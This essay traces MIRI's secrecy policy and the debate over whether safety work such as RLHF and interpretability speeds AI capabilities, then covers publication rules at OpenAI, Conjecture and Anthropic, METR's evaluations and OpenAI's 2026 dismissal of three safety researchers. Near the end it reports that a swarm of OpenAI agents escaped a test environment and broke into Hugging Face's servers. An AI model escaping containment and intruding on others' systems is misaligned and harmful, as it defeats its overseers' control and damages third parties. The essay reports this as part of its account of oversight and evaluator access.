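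In the wider discussion, one critic argued that the rule hid almost nothing of value, because nobody could work out how to build an AI from a list of people with secret projects. The critic said MIRI could have let researchers say that they had a secret project without saying what it was. A defender of strict rules replied that by the time a group knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to start learning how to keep one. This is a good reason to practise secrecy early, but it does not explain why MIRI should restrict what colleagues can ask each other, which makes it harder for them to find mistakes.

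Taylor believed that the atmosphere had harmed her. In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, during which she believed she could destroy the world with her thoughts. She asked whether this was surprising when people had encouraged her for more than a year to consider that a blog post about AI forecasting might destroy the world. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, blamed other influences, and many readers found him more persuasive. By the time Taylor responded in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), his comment had a score of 382 and her post had 61. Those votes cannot settle what caused her illness. Several people who disagreed with her about the cause still thought that feeling heavily responsible for the world's survival could be dangerous to people in the field.

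### What became of the private research

Soares had expected the rule to speed up MIRI's research significantly. A year after announcing it, MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed by the concrete results. In December 2020 it published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that MIRI was moving too slowly, given how soon its leaders thought AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was.

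Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and others tried to rescue the project. MIRI named two lines of public research as its most interesting work of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

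The failure does not prove that secrecy was a mistake, since an open project might have failed too. But there is no visible sign of the faster progress that MIRI hoped for. Clark's hope of learning from the experiment has also mostly not been met, because outsiders cannot compare what MIRI found with what it might have found by working openly.

MIRI appears never to have published a technical account of the private work. In 2022 it decided to share more of its thinking and released a strategy paper that Yudkowsky had drafted in 2017 about how to run an AGI project safely. Staff had wanted to release the draft for years but had never managed a revision they liked.

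MIRI may still have a reason to keep the technical work private. Many people there, including Soares, kept some hope in the theory even after he called the project a failure, and a method that fails to make AI transparent might still contain an idea that makes it more capable. But while the work stays private, other people looking for an alternative to gradient descent cannot learn what MIRI tried or where it got stuck, and they may spend years repeating its mistakes.

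*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes an arrangement that might have avoided some of this, in which the best researchers would gather in one organisation and share ideas openly with each other without spreading dangerous ones outside. It argues that MIRI had not lived up to its potential as such a place. If Taylor's account is right, MIRI at times limited sharing among its own researchers too, and so lost some of the benefit that was supposed to make up for its isolation.

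### From research to policy

After 2020, MIRI spent two years looking for a better plan but found no technical one that its leaders wanted to make their main focus. MIRI (2024) later told supporters that it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research during this period. Early in 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, or at least to build the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

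Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. After the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. One person at MIRI recorded a dissent, arguing that research was still what the organization did best and that technical evidence would influence regulators more than philosophical arguments would.

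The new strategy departed from differential progress, which was based on the belief that nobody could stop AI and that safety research therefore had to advance faster. In the race model, MIRI had spent years trying to increase *s* without increasing *a*. It was now trying to make *a* negative by delaying AGI. Spillover is a much smaller problem for this kind of work, because a draft treaty does not show anyone how to build an AI. Keeping the work secret would also defeat its purpose. Some of MIRI's mathematical research apparently continued elsewhere, since a reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter wished "the new Agent Foundations team" well and treated it as separate from MIRI.

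By December 2025, MIRI had one team for communication and another for governance, and supported only "a small amount" of technical alignment research of its own (MIRI 2025). Soares and Yudkowsky had become its best-known spokesmen through their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The governance team had published a draft international agreement to prevent this.

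MIRI continued in this direction in 2026. *Announcing* (2026), its June newsletter, introduced AI StopWatch, a news and analysis service, and reported that MIRI's governance team would present six papers at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. The newsletter also pointed readers to a memo on China's willingness to take part in global AI governance. The memo collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures, and MIRI updated it in October. MIRI also offered readers a thousand free electronic copies of the book to keep or give away.

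## Human feedback and interpretability: later safety work that improved AI systems

MIRI's research is a weak test of the worry that safety work would speed up AGI, because hardly anyone building AI used it. Developers did use two later lines of safety research: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's judgments of its behaviour, and interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers.

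### Training a language model on people's preferences

A language model learns to write by predicting what comes next in a large amount of text. This makes it good at continuing a document but unreliable at following instructions. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories instead of writing the story.

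RLHF was a way to fix this. Researchers had first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
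3. The language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

The reward model gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines its prediction:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the rankings. The reward model can then score far more answers than 40 contractors could read. It only approximates their preferences, so the third step also penalises the language model for answering too differently from the version trained by imitation.

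The researchers called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, 21 percent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 percent of GPT-3's.

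Training the largest InstructGPT also took little computing, less than 2 percent of what GPT-3's original training had taken. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. This pleased them because developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that costs little. But the result also meant that a safety team had improved OpenAI's product more than making the model a hundred times larger would have.

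RLHF improved the model's usefulness more than its underlying ability. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in. People can prefer a small model that answers their question to a larger, more capable one that doesn't. RLHF also made the model more useful to people with bad aims. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's. Yudkowsky had feared that a theory of stable goals would work for any goal, and this was partly true of RLHF, a much cruder technique.

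### The dispute over ChatGPT

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same methods as InstructGPT, adding conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022). Two weeks earlier, Meta had released a chatbot called Galactica, which it withdrew after people complained that it invented historical events. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* reported that both chatbots ran on the same basic technology and that OpenAI had used human feedback to improve its own. One estimate put ChatGPT at 100 million monthly users by January.

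That month Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He described it as a first step towards supervising AI whose work people cannot easily judge. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, need the same technical ingredients. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought even the basic version was impractical. He also thought people learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it.

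Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer (0.3 percent of four years is about four days). He reasoned that safety researchers are a small share of the field and are not trying to accelerate it, and that others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important.

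A critic on LessWrong could not see how Christiano could believe this just after ChatGPT's success. The critic thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He or she argued that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano replied that the chat format and the ease of access mattered more, because people had not realised how good language models already were. He thought that training the model to imitate good conversations, without reinforcement learning, would have had much the same effect.

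Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough test of this. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human demonstrations and highly rated outputs. It used reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003, which it released a few days before ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) reported that the newer model handled more complex instructions and wrote longer, better text. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so the comparison couldn't prove much for either side. The critic later cited Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, as an example of how a product is unsellable without RLHF, but that claim relied on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

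The two came closer to agreement when they compared numbers in the comments on Christiano's post. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was a rise of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano thought such a rise might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He also thought AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic guessed that the extra money was three to five times as harmful as average AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks, only part of which would be due to RLHF.

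All of these figures are guesses, and they mostly measure ChatGPT's effect in money. The critic also saw a smaller chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies enormously. Hassabis described the period after its release as war, which suggests that this possibility should count for more than a few weeks of faster progress toward AGI, since companies in a race may also spend less time on safety.

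Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, then Christiano's work had done no good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If RLHF was inevitable, both *s* and *a* are smaller in the race model, so the work was worthwhile only if having RLHF early helped safety researchers more than companies. Christiano believed it did. He thought people were doing little useful safety work in any given week of 2018, so losing a week did little harm, and that most effective work would come when people could study systems that were close to dangerous. He also expected that keeping AI unhelpful would only delay progress and make it more abrupt later.

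Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thought Christiano had only partly addressed the consequences. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argued that practical alignment work makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. Nobody would build nuclear bombs if they went off at random, so making a dangerous technology controllable gives people a reason to build it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, added that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, even if it stays under their control. If so, making AI perfectly obedient would leave most of the danger in place. Christiano was mainly worried about AI that people cannot control, so he and Nielsen would still disagree about RLHF even if they agreed on how many weeks sooner AGI would arrive because of it.

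### Work that more people cannot speed up

Researchers often defend work like this by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. Soares rejected that defence in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), using a simple model in which making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on in parallel. The other 100 form four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join, because each step depends on the one before.

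If AGI is 26 years away, researchers can finish with a year to spare. Now suppose that someone completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years. AGI arrives in year 24, when the four long projects still need another year. The date on which the whole theory is ready depends on its slowest part:

time needed = the longer of 25 years and the time the parallel work takes

The parallel work would have been done on time anyway, so finishing it early makes *s* zero. If *a* is two, the margin falls from one year to minus one, even though the project would have looked like an enormous success when measured in person-years.

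Soares thought that theoretical work on minds and optimisation is mostly sequential, and may even need a new generation of researchers who grow up with half-finished ideas. Observing how existing systems behave is more parallel, since many people can do it at once. This explains how he could defend research on logical uncertainty in 2015, though he expected it to shorten timelines, and still object to much practical alignment work in 2022. He thought the theory shortened the sequential work, which adding more researchers could not speed up.

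One reader asked whether building AGI also requires sequential work. If it does, and safety researchers contribute only to the parallel part of capabilities work, they may not make AGI arrive sooner. The reader suspected that Soares thought AGI needed few further insights. Another reader doubted that the long theoretical projects were necessary. If rough, practical alignment methods are good enough for AI at about the human level, that AI can help researchers prepare for the next one.

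How much work people can do in parallel also depends on their tools. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide and coordinate research as a technology itself, and gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example. Such tools might shorten Soares's 25-year projects, though AGI developers would have them too.

Someone else, replying to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the note, complained more generally that people can argue that a project's net effect is good or bad, so motivated reasoning leads them to decide that their own work is good. This is a fair criticism of RLHF researchers, but it applies equally to Soares, whose model favours the kind of research MIRI did.

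### Induction heads and new architectures

Many safety researchers hope that interpretability will let them check whether an AI is deceiving people. In 2022 Anthropic researchers published a study of induction heads, small mechanisms inside the transformer networks behind modern language models. An induction head finds an earlier place where the current word appeared and copies whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned Yitang Zhang and "Yitang" comes up again, the induction head makes "Zhang" a more likely next word.

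People designing new kinds of network soon used this finding, as the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes. A transformer compares each word with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. In December 2022 the designers of an architecture called H3, short for Hungry Hungry Hippos, proposed a way to handle long texts with less computation. They wanted it to perform associative recall, in which a network sees a list of pairs and must then supply the partner of one item. They drew on Anthropic's study to sketch how a transformer does this. The designers of a second architecture, Hyena, built on H3 and wrote that their work would not have been possible without such research.

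So the spillover was real, but the post's author did not expect either architecture to shorten timelines much. Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher, replied that other designers had also credited interpretability, but that none of the resulting advances he knew of had kept working in larger networks. Chan did not find this very reassuring, because so few improvements of any kind keep working at scale that a short run of failures is weak evidence, and a single success could matter a great deal.

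Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credited interpretability with much more than Chan did. Years of research on how attention works in transformers, including why some words attract so much attention, have led to many fundamental improvements. Potts saw such improvements, which others feared as spillover, as a sign that the field was working. He counted engineers' informal analyses as interpretability, which partly explains why his verdict differed from Chan's. He also wanted researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models.

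### Whether to publish interpretability research

H3 prompted Chan and Marius Hobbhahn to write *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They suspected that tools more useful for alignment would also be more useful for capabilities. If so, the field might have been harmless so far only because its tools were still poor. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing riskier work to a few trusted people first. They thought that finding one more small mechanism in a network carries little risk, but that a basic insight into how networks store information might make them both easier to understand and much cheaper to run.

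They also collected other researchers' opinions. One, Lucius, thought proper alignment requires enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. He expected that understanding to bring massive capability gains, and wanted researchers to set up ways of sharing secrets before they needed them. Neel Nanda strongly opposed secrecy, because interpretability was important and people were still bad at it. He thought choosing the right research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it. Stephen Casper agreed that work too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing. He also pointed out that RLHF was already changing the world, while interpretability might matter little to engineers.

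In the discussion of H3, one critic argued that interpretability findings would mostly benefit capabilities, because improving capabilities is easier and more people are trying to do it. The critic preferred research into what AI systems value, which should have fewer other uses. Someone replied that the ease of improving capabilities could instead make findings more useful to alignment. If developers already have many ways to improve a model, another may add little, but a single workable method could be hugely valuable in alignment, where hardly anything works. This reply weakens the critic's argument, though the person who made it did not claim to know which effect was larger.

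A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post saw no reason to treat interpretability as a special case. The commenter thought people should withhold a finding if they have a specific reason to think it dangerous, as physicists once did with some research on nuclear fission, but not out of general caution. MIRI's 2018 rule, by contrast, had made withholding findings the default.

### Measuring the overlap

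Most of these arguments rely on intuition about which research helps with what. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely models' scores on safety tests track their general capabilities. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, using the weighted combination that varied most across the models. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the two orders are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

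| What a high score indicates | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers people like | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 78% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
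| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests mostly tracked general capability. A company could therefore report progress on safety just by training a larger model, a practice that Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. More capable models did worse on other tests, so progress on those requires work beyond ordinary development. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who creates a safety test report its correlation with capability.

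Ren and colleagues also found that verbal arguments were poor predictors of how closely safety tests correlate with capability. Similar arguments suggest that resisting misleading text and resisting jailbreaks are both separate from capability, but only resisting jailbreaks proved to be. This is a reason for caution about choosing "focused" research by argument, as Soares and Fallenstein did in 2014. It does not show that their choices were wrong, because their topics had no tests to correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability for the same reason.

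A high correlation shows that more capable models score better on a safety test. It doesn't measure the spillover people originally worried about, in which safety research makes models more capable. To test that, researchers have to apply a safety method to a model and compare it before and after. Ouyang and colleagues did this with InstructGPT and found that the model scored lower on some ability tests but was a far more popular product. RLHF may have sped up AI mainly by making people want to use it and pay for it, which an ability test would not measure.

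Ren and colleagues described a more direct case in scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers often test its methods by whether a model answers hard questions correctly, so many of the methods amounted to ways of getting more right answers. Ren and colleagues observed that people increasingly used the term for giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning and for improving its mathematics.

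## Publication rules at OpenAI and other AI organisations

The companies that build the most capable AI now keep much of their research secret. This is roughly what Yudkowsky wanted AGI developers to do, but an organisation can have at least four reasons for withholding a result:

- Hastening AGI: careless builders could use the result to reach AGI sooner.
- Misuse: people with bad aims could use a system that already works, for example to write propaganda.
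- Security: thieves could steal a model, or attackers could learn how to get around a company's defences.
- Commercial advantage: competitors could copy the result.

MIRI's early worry was mainly that its research would speed up the development of AGI. A company that had never heard of MIRI could have other reasons to restrict publication, so a rule that resembles MIRI's is weak evidence of MIRI's influence. In a few cases, documents show where a rule came from.

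### The promise of openness and the case against it

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December as a non-profit that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that they feared a single AI far more powerful than anything else, and expected that many AIs in many hands would keep the occasional bad actor in check. When Levy asked whether this approach would help a Dr. Evil, Musk called it an excellent question and said they had debated it quite a bit.

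Six days after the announcement, Scott Alexander attacked the plan in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* He thought the founders should worry less about Dr. Evil, who wants to do harm, than about Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but wants to finish first. Dr. Evil could control a superintelligence only if someone had already solved the hardest problem. Alexander then imagined a careful rival, Dr. Good, who discovers the principles of AI and spends years on testing before building anything powerful. He argued that if Dr. Good published those principles before the testing was done, Dr. Amoral could use them and skip the tests, so openness would let the most careless person in the world decide how fast AI advances.

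This is very close to the institute's argument, though Alexander presented it as Nick Bostrom's view and referred readers to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the argument assumes AI will go quickly from the level of a cow to far beyond humans and will be hard to control, so nobody will have time to benefit from owning a copy. If AI instead improves slowly and is easy to control, he wrote, OpenAI's plan makes sense because it stops one company from monopolising a powerful technology. AI has since improved gradually enough to weaken the assumption about speed, but developers still cannot reliably control what they build.

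Alexander ended by hoping that OpenAI's leaders had a process for deciding "which results not to share too quickly".

### Sutskever's reply

One of those leaders, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, responded to the essay privately within weeks. On 2 January 2016, he emailed Musk a link to it and wrote that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the email to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director.

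Sutskever began his answer by summarising "the article". He wrote that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then sharing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He added that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". Everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, he wrote, but it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied, "Yup".

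OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk, and removed the name of the person who had sent the essay. A court exhibit reproduced in the newsletter Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that Hassabis sent it. OpenAI's post also quoted the key passage without its last part, in which Sutskever said that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes".

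So the remark was a reply to Alexander's essay, and OpenAI's founders knew of the worry about helping careless builders within a month of the launch. The emails do not mention the institute, and they do not show that the essay changed Sutskever's mind, since he may already have thought this. They show that OpenAI's public and private positions differed early on. Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, but three weeks after the launch Sutskever, the research director, was planning for a time when it would not be. Hassabis also had something to gain from a less open OpenAI, because openness was helping a rival hire researchers.

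### Bostrom's analysis

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), published in a journal the following year, was the first careful academic treatment of the question. He pointed out that a laboratory can be open about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and that these kinds of openness can have quite different effects. The circle of people discussing the question was small, and his acknowledgements include Luke Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman, who had both worked at MIRI, and all three founders of DeepMind.

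Bostrom expected openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. Code costs almost nothing to copy, so sharing it lets more people use what already exists. He also thought the benefits of near-term AI would probably outweigh harms such as lost jobs.

He was less sure about the medium term, meaning long enough for new research to reach practical use. Sharing results saves other researchers from repeating the work, but a company that cannot profit from its ideas may spend less on finding them. Some reasons to do open research would remain. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation, and the most talented young ones have the most to gain from it, so a laboratory that wants to hire them has a selfish reason to be open. Sutskever had given Musk this reason.

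The long-term danger was a closer race around the time when someone builds advanced AI. Bostrom thought openness about source code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could have this effect. To see why, let *L* be the leading project's head start and *d* the delay that a safety method causes. The leader can use the method and still finish first only if

*d* < *L*

If the leader is twelve months ahead and the method takes nine months, the leader has time to use it. But if the leader's published code and science help the second project catch up to within four months, the leader has to skip the method or risk losing. Openness could therefore leave the world less safe even if it didn't make AGI arrive any sooner, which is the case where *a* is zero in the race model.

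By contrast, Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good both for people alive now and for future generations. Whether other kinds of openness are good may depend on whose interests count. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now has more reason to accept a riskier race if it brings the benefits of AI within those people's lifetimes.

Bostrom's division is easy to apply when a safety measure is separate from the rest of an AI. Yudkowsky thought safety measures mostly are not separate. If he was right, a full account of how to make an AGI safe would belong in both of Bostrom's categories.

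### The Charter and GPT-2

In April 2018 OpenAI published Sutskever's expectation as a principle in its Charter, a statement of how it would pursue its mission. OpenAI said it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, and expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. MIRI's decision to keep most of its research private came seven months later, so it cannot have inspired the Charter.

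The Charter's approach is close to Bostrom's, but nothing in it shows that OpenAI took the idea from him. Like Bostrom, OpenAI feared a late race without time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead. But the Charter said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities, because safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Sharing safety research while advancing capabilities is almost the reverse of what the institute had planned in the early 2000s.

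Commercial advantage was becoming a reason for secrecy, though the Charter does not list it as one. OpenAI later said that it had realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, and that by the end of that year it had decided to create a for-profit company. Investors who put in that much money are unlikely to want competitors to get the results for free.

The first well-known use of the new principle was meant to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse or spam, so it released only a much smaller version and quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less.

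OpenAI withheld the large model, the training data and the training code, but published a technical paper. That makes sense for preventing misuse, because a spammer with little skill needs a finished model. A careless AGI builder would have found the paper more useful, because it showed that a model with over ten times the parameters and data of its predecessor learned tasks such as translation and summarisation without specific training. Someone who mainly feared bringing AGI closer would have thought hardest about whether to publish this finding.

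The announcement also said that nobody could control this kind of research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". OpenAI treated this slowdown as a difficulty, whereas Wei Dai would have seen it as a reason to control the research.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. After the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, it released one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model nine months after the first announcement. Meanwhile, four research organisations studied the larger versions under agreements with OpenAI. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse. Some people there discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI found no sign that they had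 written any code for it. OpenAI admitted that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

OpenAI could not have kept the model secret for much longer. Students at Brown University built a similar model and published it, partly to prove that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made his own copy and planned to release it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable because motivated people could replicate the model from what OpenAI had already described.

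In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about releasing GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing steadily more capable systems so that society can adapt to each one. A company can follow this practice without telling outsiders how its systems work. Unlike the Charter, Altman's five principles include no commitment to publish any research.

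### Conjecture's procedure

Leahy later helped found Conjecture, a London company that works on AI alignment. Its rules are the clearest case of the early worry shaping policy outside MIRI. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) uses information that brings AGI closer as its example of an information hazard, and thanks Yudkowsky, Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, among others, for feedback. Conjecture noted that people had written a lot about such hazards but had rarely produced rules an organisation could follow.

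The policy puts each project at one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know |
|---|---|
| Public | Anyone |
| Private | A particular group, such as Conjecture's staff |
| Secret | Named individuals |

Every restricted project has a list of the people who know about it. The project's leader and a coordinator responsible for information hazards decide how to classify it. If a researcher discovered a way to train large networks with half the computing power, for example, the leader and coordinator might make the project secret and name three colleagues who could work on it. The researcher could discuss it freely with those three but would need permission to tell anyone else.

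This settles in writing a question that had caused trouble at MIRI, where former colleagues remembered different rules about what they could ask each other. The policy gives less guidance on what counts as dangerous. One reader pointed out that it listed five kinds of information to presume hazardous but otherwise described only a process, leaving the substantive decisions to the leader and the coordinator. Two careful people could therefore follow the process exactly and reach opposite decisions.

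Conjecture also decided not to release its machine learning models by default. This was a change for Leahy, who had co-founded EleutherAI, an open collective that built language models and gave them away. Staff said that openness makes it hard for a public community to handle information hazards. EleutherAI kept its own policy of working in public.

### What laboratories withhold

Leading laboratories rarely describe their secrecy the way Conjecture did. By 2024 some of OpenAI's safety staff thought it was holding back research to protect its image. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. If Kokotajlo was right, OpenAI's motive was closest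 to commercial advantage, and it was withholding the kind of research that its Charter had promised to share more of.

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models but removes parts of them. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Keeping training methods secret may also slow down careless developers, but that would be a side effect of commercial secrecy, which is common in many industries.

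Because of this secrecy, the public has to trust companies about safety evidence it cannot see, much as donors once had to trust Yudkowsky's judgment that a theory they could not see would be dangerous. Anthropic responds by letting outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. The main outside reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before they answer. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of an Anthropic risk report containing five passages that Anthropic had removed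 before publication. Readers of such a review cannot check the removed passages, but they know that someone outside the company has read them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them, and in October 2026 OpenAI and three of its former safety staff disagreed publicly about what such employees may share. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. OpenAI dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team.

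All three published accounts of what the company had told them. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that Korbak was told orally, without details, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

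In a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers denied leaking to the news site *The Information* concerns about whether people could monitor the company's latest model. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end or limit METR's work. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

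OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

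Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information it accuses the three of mishandling, and they can report only what they did and what the company told them. Wang's account fits OpenAI's statement that more than contact with evaluators was involved, though she denies doing anything wrong. Korbak's and Balesni's accounts suggest that contact with evaluators was at least part of it.

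Neither side has suggested that the information would bring AGI closer. Balesni understood the accusation to be about company property, a commercial matter, but "sensitive information" could also cover security or an executive's private correspondence. Whether the employees did harm would have to be judged differently in each case.

### What evaluators may publish

A week after the dispute became public, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also gave up the power to stop METR from publishing risk assessments. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

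The earlier terms were much stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither power, and its feedback led only to minor changes. This restraint is encouraging, but an evaluator who knows that a company can veto a report may soften it before the company sees it. Removing the veto reduces this risk even if Anthropic would never have used it.

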